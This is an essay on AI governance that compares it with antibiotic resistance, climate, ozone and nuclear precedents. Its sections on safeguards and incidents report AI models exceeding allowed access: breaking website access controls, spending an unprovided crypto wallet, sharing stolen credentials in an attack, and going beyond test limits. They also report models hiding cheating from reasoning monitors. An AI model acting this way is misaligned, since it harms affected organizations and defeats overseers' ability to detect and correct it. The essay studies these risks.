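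At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, world leaders promised to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from the 4.95 million estimated for 2019 to about 4.46 million. Negotiators had dropped an early draft's target of cutting antibiotic use on farms by 30%. The target for deaths will be hard to check, because these deaths are estimated with statistical models rather than counted directly, and a change in the model could easily look like success or failure. The estimate for 2021 was 4.71 million, almost halfway to the target, but this is weak evidence of progress because the two figures come from different studies and precautions against COVID-19 reduced many other infections that year.

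The 2024 declaration also called for a revised global plan. The World Organisation for Animal Health's 183 members adopted the revision on 21 May 2026 (WOAH, 2026), and WHO's members followed two days later, according to *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (WHO, 2026). The new plan runs to 2036 and is not legally binding. It puts less emphasis on new drugs and more on preventing infection through vaccines, clean water and hygiene. Prevention should be easier to achieve, because a country that prevents infections helps its own citizens even if other countries do nothing.

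The draft of the new plan estimates that prevention, research and better use of drugs could together avert more than 110 million deaths by 2050. Resistance is forecast to directly cause about 39 million deaths, so at least 71 million of the deaths averted would be ones that resistance does not directly cause. This is a good argument for the spending. It also means a government could do much of what the plan recommends for ordinary public health reasons, without any interest in protecting antibiotics for the rest of the world.

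The main dispute was over sharing technology. Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia held up the plan in February 2026 because a draft said companies would transfer patents and manufacturing knowledge only on "voluntary and mutually agreed" terms. They wanted to keep the right to override drug patents in an emergency. The final text refers instead to international and national rules. Britain and Germany accepted it but said they would still read it to mean voluntary transfers. Governments that disagree about patents could therefore sign the same plan, but the disagreement will return when a poor country wants to make a patented antibiotic.

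Few plans have money because the benefits of conserving a drug come later and mostly go to other people, while finance ministries have to pay now. Health ministries already know that resistance kills, and they can see it in their own hospitals. In 2023 about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant. In December 2026 ministers met in Abuja, Nigeria, to discuss a draft compact that again asked governments to include resistance in their ordinary budgets.

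### A panel modeled on the climate panel

The 2024 declaration also asked for an independent panel to assess the evidence, and the people who designed it looked to the IPCC. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) set out what they thought was worth copying from it. Hannah Hughes, a political scientist at Aberystwyth University, has studied the IPCC since 2008. For the paper, the three also consulted 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or researched it.

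Their main advice was to involve the people who would have to act on the findings, as the IPCC involves governments. This brings politics into the work, so Hughes and colleagues recommend rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. They also wanted poorer countries to take a real part. The IPCC pays for some of their delegates and experts to travel, but it has no mandate to build research capacity in those countries. Including these countries matters even more for resistance, because they suffer most of the deaths.

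Hughes and colleagues also point out that the IPCC's reports have fed into treaty negotiations since 1990. Good rules cannot give the new panel that role, because countries are not negotiating a treaty on resistance. Its findings will go to governments that have a voluntary plan and, in most cases, too little money to carry it out. The panel may help them spend that money better, for example by comparing the lives saved by vaccines with those saved by new laboratories, but it cannot supply more.

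Four international agencies, responsible for health, food, animals and the environment, launched the panel in Abuja on 7 December 2026. It has no experts yet, but allAfrica reports that the agencies will issue an open call for 30, who will serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. The UN Environment Programme will host the secretariat in Nairobi and hopes the panel can hold its first full meeting in 2027. A month before the launch, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) was still inviting people to complete a survey about the panel.

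Unlike the IPCC, which avoids telling governments what to do, the new panel will also propose responses, according to CIDRAP's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*, a University of Minnesota news brief. This could make its advice more useful, but it could also start the kind of arguments with farmers or drug companies that the IPCC's rule was meant to avoid. Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, lists secure funding among the panel's basic needs. The European Union has promised €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). That may pay for a small staff, but it would do little to help poorer countries do their own research.

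Governments agreed to create the UN's AI panel in the same month of 2024, and it published its first report in July 2026, before the panel on resistance had been launched. One probable reason is that the General Assembly set up the AI panel by itself, while four agencies with different members and interests had to agree on the resistance panel. Using a familiar model saves little time if the bodies adopting it must first settle who is in charge.

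### What the ozone treaty could add

A panel cannot solve the volunteer's dilemma over new drugs, so Weldon and colleagues suggest following the example of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries contribute. They would strengthen two existing funds for antibiotic development, GARDP and CARB-X, by making voluntary contributions compulsory and basing each country's share on its wealth or its antimicrobial use. A charge based on use would also give governments a small reason to discourage waste. Kevin Outterson, a co-author, has led CARB-X and so has an interest in its funding, but the proposal does follow from the dilemma they describe.

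The ozone treaty is a less useful model for conserving antibiotics. Countries could stop making CFCs once they had substitutes, and the treaty's fund could then stop paying for the switch. A fund for antibiotics would have to keep paying indefinitely, because doctors will always need antibiotics and bacteria begin to adapt to each new one as soon as people use it.

The treaty's ban on trade with outsiders would be harmful if countries applied it to medicines. Patients outside the agreement would go untreated, and their infections would spread to its members. A ban on meat from animals given growth promoters makes more sense, because it pressures farmers without depriving anyone of treatment. The European Union adopted import rules of this kind, due to apply from September 2026.

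So far, governments have copied the expert panel, which is the easiest institution for them to support. A panel needs a modest budget and some willing experts, whereas governments would have to pay into a compulsory fund every year. The panel will be useful where officials don't know which measures work best, but much of the problem with resistance is that governments haven't paid for measures they already know work.

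### AI and safeguards that wear out

People arguing about AI often bring up climate change and nuclear weapons, but rarely antibiotic resistance. Baum and his co-authors did not include it among the four risks they compared with AI, and the 2023 extinction statement named pandemics instead.

The simplest comparison is with a shared AI safeguard that loses its value with use. Public tests of AI are one example, because they become less informative once developers have trained their models on the answers. Monitoring models' written reasoning is closer to the antibiotic case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of cheating. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat. It learned to leave out the plans and often went on cheating. Using the monitor to correct the model had made the monitor less reliable.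 But a developer that does this mainly weakens the monitoring of its own model, while a hospital that overuses an antibiotic makes it less effective for other hospitals too.

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang develops a different part of the comparison, in which competition favors behavior that escapes correction. He asks whether AI agents that start out serving people would continue to do so if they had to compete with one another. In his model, agents grow barley or hops and trade with each other to make beer, which they can send to humans or use to expand their farms.

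Suppose most agents send half their beer to humans and a few selfish ones send none. The selfish agents have twice as much to invest, so their number relative to the others doubles every round. If they begin as one agent in 100, they become the majority after seven rounds. Resistant bacteria spread in a similar way during treatment, except that a drug, rather than generosity, holds back their competitors.

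The generous agents can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. If 20% of agents are selfish, a selfish agent finds a willing partner one time in five and keeps all its beer, so it averages 0.2. A generous agent finds one four times in five and keeps half, so it averages 0.4, and the generous agents grow faster. If 40% are selfish, selfish agents average 0.4 and generous agents 0.3, so the selfish agents take over. This happens whenever selfish agents make up more than one third of the population.

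Chassang also ran simulations with 100 agents that used a language model to make decisions and revise their own written principles. Refusing to trade with selfish agents kept the others generous for longer, but not permanently. The agents that did best enforced this rule strictly while generosity was common and relaxed it when generosity became rare. They sent about a quarter more beer to humans than agents with stricter rules, though the amount still declined over time. Chassang's model shows that good behavior can disappear even if every agent starts with it. It cannot show how fast this would happen among real systems, and it assumes that agents can see one another's principles before they trade.

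Chassang finds some of the same ingredients in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The OpenAI models involved shared methods and stolen credentials on an improvised message board, and later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken idea of how the test would be scored. Information spread between agents much as plasmids carry resistance between bacteria that are not closely related, though the published accounts do not describe any agent making a full copy of itself. At least one agent refused to take part and called the attack "clearly unethical".

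Several of his recommendations come from medicine. Antibiotic doses too low to kill ordinary bacteria can still favor resistant ones, so he warns against letting AI agents practice against weak safeguards. He wants experiments that search for ways around safeguards to be overseen like research on dangerous microbes. He would also keep some advanced models out of general use, as medicine does with Reserve antibiotics, so that the agents they monitor could not adapt to them.

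These are sensible precautions, but they would work differently for AI. A developer that finds a weakness in a model it runs on its own computers can often correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can repair an antibiotic that has stopped working. Attacks may therefore lead to better AI safeguards, if the developer notices them and the model's weights are not already public. Unlike reserving an antibiotic, keeping a uniquely capable AI model in reserve might also give a company or government a great deal of power over others.

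Chassang acknowledges that the comparison between bacteria and AI fails most clearly on planning. Bacteria become resistant through chance mutations or genes picked up from other bacteria and cannot prepare for a drug they have never encountered, whereas an AI agent can read about a safeguard and work out a way around it in advance. Chassang therefore turns to a second comparison, with insurgents who hide among a larger population, and suggests training other agents to recognize and report misconduct. This would help only if the reporting agents were reliable.

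AI use also doesn't deplete any one shared resource. Laboratories can measure what share of infections resist an antibiotic, and a government can try to slow the increase by limiting prescriptions. Asking a chatbot a question uses up only electricity and computing time. Some uses of AI do weaken public trust or spoil a test, but others, such as finding and fixing flaws in software, make everyone safer. A general limit on AI use, modeled on antibiotic stewardship, would therefore restrict helpful uses along with harmful ones. It makes more sense to protect particular safeguards, for example by keeping some safety tests secret and replacing them before developers can train models on the answers.

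## Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

An institution that worked for an older risk may have worked because of something AI lacks. The ozone treaty, for example, relied on substitutes for CFCs. The table below compares the four older problems with AI on eight features that helped or hindered the people who dealt with them. The entries are rough judgments, and the column on genetic modification covers both laboratory research and crops.

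| | Climate change | Ozone loss | Genetic modification | Antibiotic resistance | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive actors** | A few large emitters, billions of fuel users | A few chemical companies | A handful of laboratories in 1974, later a few seed companies | Millions of doctors, patients and farmers | A few frontier developers, but anyone can run published models |
| **Speed** | Decades | Decades | Years | Years to decades | Months |
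| **Visibility of harm** | High | High | Feared harm has not appeared | Moderate, since researchers must estimate deaths | Low, since developers hold most of the records |
| **Agreement among experts** | High on the cause, lower on the pace | High | High on the safety of approved crops | High | Low on the worst dangers |
| **Private gain from defecting** | Moderate | Small once substitutes existed | Small in 1974, larger later | Small for each user | Very large |
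| **Reversibility** | Very slow | Slow, over decades | Farmers can drop a crop but not recall escaped genes | Partial | Developers can withdraw their own models but not published ones |
| **Substitutes** | Many, and getting cheaper | Ready within a few years | Conventional crops | Few, though prevention helps | None that experts agree is both safe and as useful |
| **Verification** | Emissions reports and satellites | Air measurements | Tests on seed and food | Laboratory samples, with weak data on farm use | Chip counts, with little access to the models |

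AI most resembles ozone depletion in that only a few companies matter. It differs most from all four problems in that it develops faster, outsiders can see less of the harm, and experts disagree more. The gain from defecting is also larger, for the reasons given in the models of an AI race.

Disagreement among experts also makes several other entries for AI uncertain. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book on world politics, points out that scientists still argue about the speed and amount of warming but not about whether it is happening. They also know that ice will keep melting long after emissions reach net zero. A government can plan for such a danger even if the timing is uncertain. AI experts disagree about whether the worst danger exists, so they can't say whether it would be reversible or how much warning people would get.

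### A gradual danger or a sudden one

People who compare AI with climate change are usually thinking of dangers that build up slowly through the actions of many people, and some of AI's dangers do. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. That dependence builds up through many separate purchases by organizations such as power companies and hospitals.

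*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes two ways wide use of AI can cause harm that tests of a single model would miss. If one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them becomes widespread. A failure can also grow much larger as it spreads among agents that depend on one another, for example in financial markets.

Suppose ten power companies each use an AI system that fails badly on one day in 1,000. If they use ten different systems that fail independently, one of the companies has a failure about every 100 days, and all ten practically never fail together. If they all use the same model and the same flaw affects every copy, all ten fail on the same day about once every three years. Each company's record looks the same in both cases, so a regulator that examined the companies one at a time would miss the difference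 between a series of local problems and a national blackout.

Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to Chatham House, a London research institute on international affairs, they now score the largest banks, supervise those above a threshold more closely and require them to hold more capital. Regulators could score AI models in a similar way, by how many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on them. Climate policy and antibiotic stewardship offer useful methods for dealing with gradual harms. Officials can measure a trend, change a rule and measure again, as Denmark did when it banned a growth promoter in farm animals and then tracked resistance.

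A sudden failure by one developer would be a different problem. It could happen during training or testing, before the model had any customers, as the attack on Hugging Face did, so limits on how widely people use AI would not prevent it. The relevant precedents are the 1974 pause, the graded precautions that biologists adopted after Asilomar, and the inspection of nuclear sites, because all of them apply before anything dangerous is released.

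The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. A government worried about shared dependence on one model would want more developers, so that companies could choose among different systems. But each additional developer could also cause a catastrophe, so a government worried about a sudden failure would prefer fewer developers under closer watch. Following a precedent that suits one danger may therefore make the other worse.

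### How soon the danger might arrive

Climate policy assumes that governments have decades. In late 2026, people who follow AI closely disagreed about whether they had even two years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, would arrive by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to speed up its own development. Part of his evidence came from METR, an independent organization that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI probably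 accounted for most of the increase.

Patel argued mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and by the autumn of 2026 it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the field's most famous open questions. He accepted that AI was much better at settling precise questions than at inventing new theories. But he thought AI research mostly needs the first skill, because a company that tries a new training method only has to find out whether it works.

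Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that step. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published three days before Patel's essay, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The rejections are evidence against full automation of AI research at that time, but a company could still gain a great deal from many small improvements that no reviewer would find interesting. METR's finding does not settle the matter either, since it concerns well-defined tasks.

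Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. They differed over a feedback loop in which AI finds ways to get more out of the same chips, and the better AI that results finds more of them. Kokotajlo thought this was more than 50% likely to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% because he thought the evidence for such a loop was too weak. His median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that the world needs a plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty might be necessary.

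Others expected the danger even sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a one-in-three chance that within a year AI would be powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless developers slowed down. All these figures are personal judgments, and they are not independent, because the forecasters read and debate one another.

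To see what the disagreement means in practice, suppose governments or scientists began work in January 2027 and moved at the speed of one of these earlier efforts.

| Earlier effort | Time it took | Finish, if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| From the biologists' 1974 letter to the Asilomar conference | 7 months | August 2027 |
| From the same letter to the first US research guidelines | 23 months | December 2028 |
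| From the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol | 30 months | July 2029 |
| From the climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force | Nearly 13 years | Late 2039 |

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research during 2027. If he is right, only a measure like the biologists' pause would be quick enough. If Patel's forecast is right, a treaty negotiated as quickly as the ozone agreement would be ready shortly before superintelligence, leaving little time to put it into effect. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median date, even a process as slow as Kyoto's would finish just in time.

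But Erdil's forecast also gives a reason to hurry. He sees about a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, so even by his estimate a treaty that took 30 months could easily come too late. The dispute therefore affects which measures governments should start with more than whether they should start. National laws, conditions on government contracts and a pause among a few developers could take effect sooner than a treaty, though each would cover fewer people.

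Slow institutions could still help with gradual harms. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change, however quickly its abilities improve. A hospital has to retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators before it depends on a new system. Risks from this kind of dependence start with adoption rather than invention, so infrastructure rules that took five years to write might arrive in time. Such rules would not help with a model that got out of control before anyone had adopted it.

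### Incidents that developers find months later

Anyone with the right instruments can measure the ozone layer, but the evidence of what an AI system did is usually in its developer's own records. In 2026, two developers found that they had overlooked some of that evidence.

OpenAI began a voluntary disclosure system on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior. A month later the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most of them happened in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money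 to complete a task.

OpenAI used a second model to grade the work in the hospital case, and the grader did not consistently flag the behavior as a problem. Developers use grades to train models, so such an error can reward the behavior they want to prevent. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

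Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily a developer can miss one. The company first examined about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, the company found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of records the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. A first filter selected 9.2 million, about 2%, and Anthropic's own model Claude reviewed them and found nothing else as serious.

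That result is reassuring, but it depends on a company's model checking the conduct of the company's own models. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Mythos 5, a later version of the Anthropic model that finds software flaws. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access, a hacking task and none of the usual cyber safeguards, so the figure is little guide to its behavior in ordinary use. The tests do show that a government body can find such behavior without relying on the developer to look for it.

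Even careful disclosure leaves outsiders with questions. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further set of cases, some on websites run by US government agencies, and judged that the damage was minimal. The company briefed the White House and the agencies but did not publicly name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to withhold the names, but without them the public cannot check whether the damage was minimal.

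Nobody can use the number of reported incidents to compare AI companies. A developer that searches 481 million records will probably find more incidents than one that searches a few thousand, and a developer that publishes nothing may look safest. Researchers who study antibiotic resistance independently combine data from many hospitals and argue openly about the method. Something similar for AI would require common rules on which records to search, what counts as an incident and how soon to report it.

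### Whether global rules need a crisis first

Chatham House argues that governments may not agree on binding global rules for AI until something goes badly wrong. Private companies control the leading models, the United States and China are competing for supremacy, and middle powers such as Britain are relying on AI for growth. A crisis could overcome this resistance by making inaction look worse than action. Chatham House cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to binding conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks.

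It also studied why some crises led to more cooperation than others, and found that the size of the disaster did not predict cooperation well. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and existing central banks and finance ministries led the response with emergency powers. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count but led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments blamed one another, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

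The third case was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain reorganized how it handles such attacks, but hardly anything changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.

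These cases suggest that a crisis caused by one AI developer would be a poor basis for agreement. Other countries could blame the developer and its government, and experts would probably disagree about what had happened, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. A failure of one widely used model that shut down banks in America, Europe and China on the same day would be more like the 2008 financial crisis. The argument that crises produce rules is therefore more convincing for dangers that build up as countries come to depend on the same systems than for the sudden failure that many treaty advocates fear most.

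A more basic objection is that the lessons of an irreversible disaster come too late. The world could learn from Chernobyl because most of it survived. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a serious AI accident that the world survives and learns from, and a 2% chance of one from which it cannot recover. The chance that the unrecoverable accident comes first is 2 in 12, or one in six. Even if the survivable accident comes first, three years of negotiation would add a risk of about 6% that an unrecoverable one happens in the meantime. These numbers are invented, but some risk of this kind exists whenever a warning is not guaranteed to come first.

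Chatham House wants governments to set up AI safety institutes and technical networks and to draft agreements in advance, so that they can act quickly when an opportunity comes. The nuclear and ozone cases support this advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost 30 years when Chernobyl exploded, and governments adopted two conventions through it within five months. The ozone convention was two months old when scientists announced the Antarctic hole, so negotiators already had a treaty they could add limits to. But the biologists of 1974 stopped work before anyone had been hurt, so a crisis is not always necessary when the group is small and the sacrifice is modest.

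### RAND's tests of fit

Michael Vermeer's study for RAND, an American research organization, compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already proposing to copy them for AI. His comparison suggests judging whether a precedent fits by whether people agree on the risk, whether there are physical things to control, and whether governments or private groups lead.

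| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the risk** | Strong | Few saw serious risks at first | Broke down over time | Strong in the 1970s, weaker since |
| **Physical things to control** | Uranium, plutonium, missiles | Network equipment | Almost none | Cell cultures and patients |
| **Who led** | Governments | Private groups, after public funding | Governments, then companies | Researchers, helped by trusted public bodies |

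AI fails the first test, at least for its worst dangers. Vermeer contrasts vague accounts of AI catastrophe with the detailed scenarios of nuclear war that planners could use. He adds that the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, pictures of later weapons tests and accidents such as Chernobyl gave the public a lasting fear of nuclear technology, and that AI may never inspire such fear. He thinks speculative risks are unlikely to support a strong agreement. Incidents since he wrote in 2024 have made some of the danger more concrete, but not enough for experts to agree.

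AI gives a mixed result on the second test. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which officials can count, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. The American government tried for years to limit the export of encryption software, but people copied it anyway, and courts questioned whether the government could restrict its publication. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that relies mainly on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

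The chips may also give less control in future. Goemans and colleagues list several ways to make a finished model more capable without training a new one. Users can let it compute for longer before it answers, connect it to tools and other models, or give it access to restricted data. In one experiment they cite, a small published model performed as well as larger reasoning models when researchers had it combine many attempts at an answer. Each of these methods costs far less than training a leading model, so a rule that covers only the biggest training runs would miss some of the danger. Most of the team work for an AI developer, which might welcome attention to what other people do with its models, but they still want controls on the models themselves.

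On the third test, AI belongs largely to private companies. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, which could agree to limit their own arsenals in exchange for limits on others'. A government that signs an AI treaty would have to impose it on companies whose cooperation it also wants for economic growth and defense. Vermeer considers encryption a warning too, because policy failed when officials set national security against the commercial interests of American firms.

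Vermeer uses these tests to describe three possible futures. If dangerous AI remains expensive and needs physical inputs that officials can monitor, nuclear control would be a useful model. If AI poses little danger, private standards bodies like those that run the internet would be enough. If it becomes both dangerous and easy to build, he suggests the genetic engineering model, in which researchers and trusted public bodies develop norms together. But AI now fits more than one of these descriptions. The leading models are costly to train, while anyone can download slightly older ones, and many ordinary uses carry little risk.

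His account of genetic engineering is also too favorable. He treats it as having no military uses because he judges it by the policies of the 1970s, but researchers' norms did not stop the secret Soviet weapons program of that time. AI has military uses, so a system based on shared norms would face the same problem from the start.

### The case for nuclear control

People who prefer the nuclear comparison can point to governments' success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count only ten have ever built them, although dozens could have, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Governments limited the spread of weapons while sharing nuclear power for peaceful use. This shows that states can limit a technology that offers great military advantage, which neither the climate treaties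 nor the ozone treaty had to do.

The nuclear case also fits the sudden kind of danger better than any of the environmental ones. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because failures in both could be catastrophic and irreversible. Self-interest is enough to make a government fear such a failure and support inspections, even if it doesn't care about foreigners or future generations. It can also offer other countries the technology's peaceful benefits in exchange for their restraint. Vermeer thinks an international AI agency should be designed around that exchange, so that countries can use advanced AI without building their own.

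Sharing technology can also do harm. Vermeer notes that the American program to spread peaceful nuclear technology probably helped some countries toward a bomb, though it also created much of the inspection system. AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology. Makrehchi argues that AI governance would have to work at "software speed" and that treaties like those used in arms control may be too slow.

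The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stopped new countries from getting nuclear weapons and left the existing arsenals in place. If the greatest danger from AI is that a leading developer will lose control of its newest model, an agreement that only kept AI from spreading would not reduce that danger. Inspectors would have to start with the most powerful countries, where nuclear inspection has always been weakest. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better guide to tracking chips and keeping dangerous models away from new actors than to supervising the leading companies.

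### The case for resilience and ordinary law

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think many people on both sides of the debate pay too little attention to the institutions that will decide how people use AI. Some AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that expectation and conclude that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response.

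*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. On that view, ordinary rules may be enough to govern it. Makrehchi takes the catastrophic risks seriously but thinks that standards, audits and legal liability can govern most current uses, such as coding assistants and customer service.

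Resilience has a political advantage that none of the treaties had. A country protects its own people, whatever other countries do, when it repairs its software, keeps its power grid able to run without AI and improves its detection of new diseases. It does not have to trust China or the United States, agree on a forecast or define superintelligence. Much of the work would be worth doing even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong, just as clean water and vaccines are worth having whether or not they slow antibiotic resistance. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that people who resist every change can block real benefits, citing opposition to self-driving cars as an example.

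Liability law works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected cost to the developer is only $5 billion, since it can lose at most its whole value. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the company. Liability does give the company the right incentive for harms it can pay for in full, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund.

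Resilience also takes time to build, and it helps only if the harm leaves something to protect. A hospital can prepare for a day without AI, but it is much harder to say what would protect a country from systems that could outwit its officials and that nobody could switch off. Kapoor and colleagues favor a broad set of defenses, including making AI systems do what people intend, and do not claim that resilience is enough. How much anyone should rely on resilience depends partly on the timing dispute, because a society with 15 years to strengthen its defenses can do much more than one with two.

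### Several problems and several models

The simplest response to these mismatches is to stop looking for a single precedent. Vermeer concludes that AI resembles each of his examples in some ways but matches none of them, and Makrehchi combines strict safety rules for catastrophic risks with training for workers, competition policy and open standards. On this view, a labor ministry can track AI's effects on employment, financial regulators can watch for institutions relying on the same model, and a specialized inspectorate can examine the most dangerous training runs. Governments could regulate medical chatbots without first agreeing on the risk of extinction. A country could also join only the agreements it accepted, as governments did with the separate agreements on nuclear testing, nuclear materials and missiles.

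This approach fits the evidence better than any single comparison, but the problems are easier to divide up than the technology. One model can repair software for a browser company, break into outside systems during a test and run part of a power grid in the same year, and three regulators might each examine it for a different purpose. Goemans and colleagues propose separate rules for models, the companies that make them, the systems that others build on them and the cloud services that run them, and they acknowledge that some of these face serious legal and technical obstacles.

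Regulators that work by sector would also tend to examine models late. Health and bank regulators have no reason to look at a model until a hospital or bank wants to use it. The sudden failures that people fear most could happen before either regulator had heard of the model. Governments that choose several institutions would still have to give one of them access to models during training and the power to order a halt.
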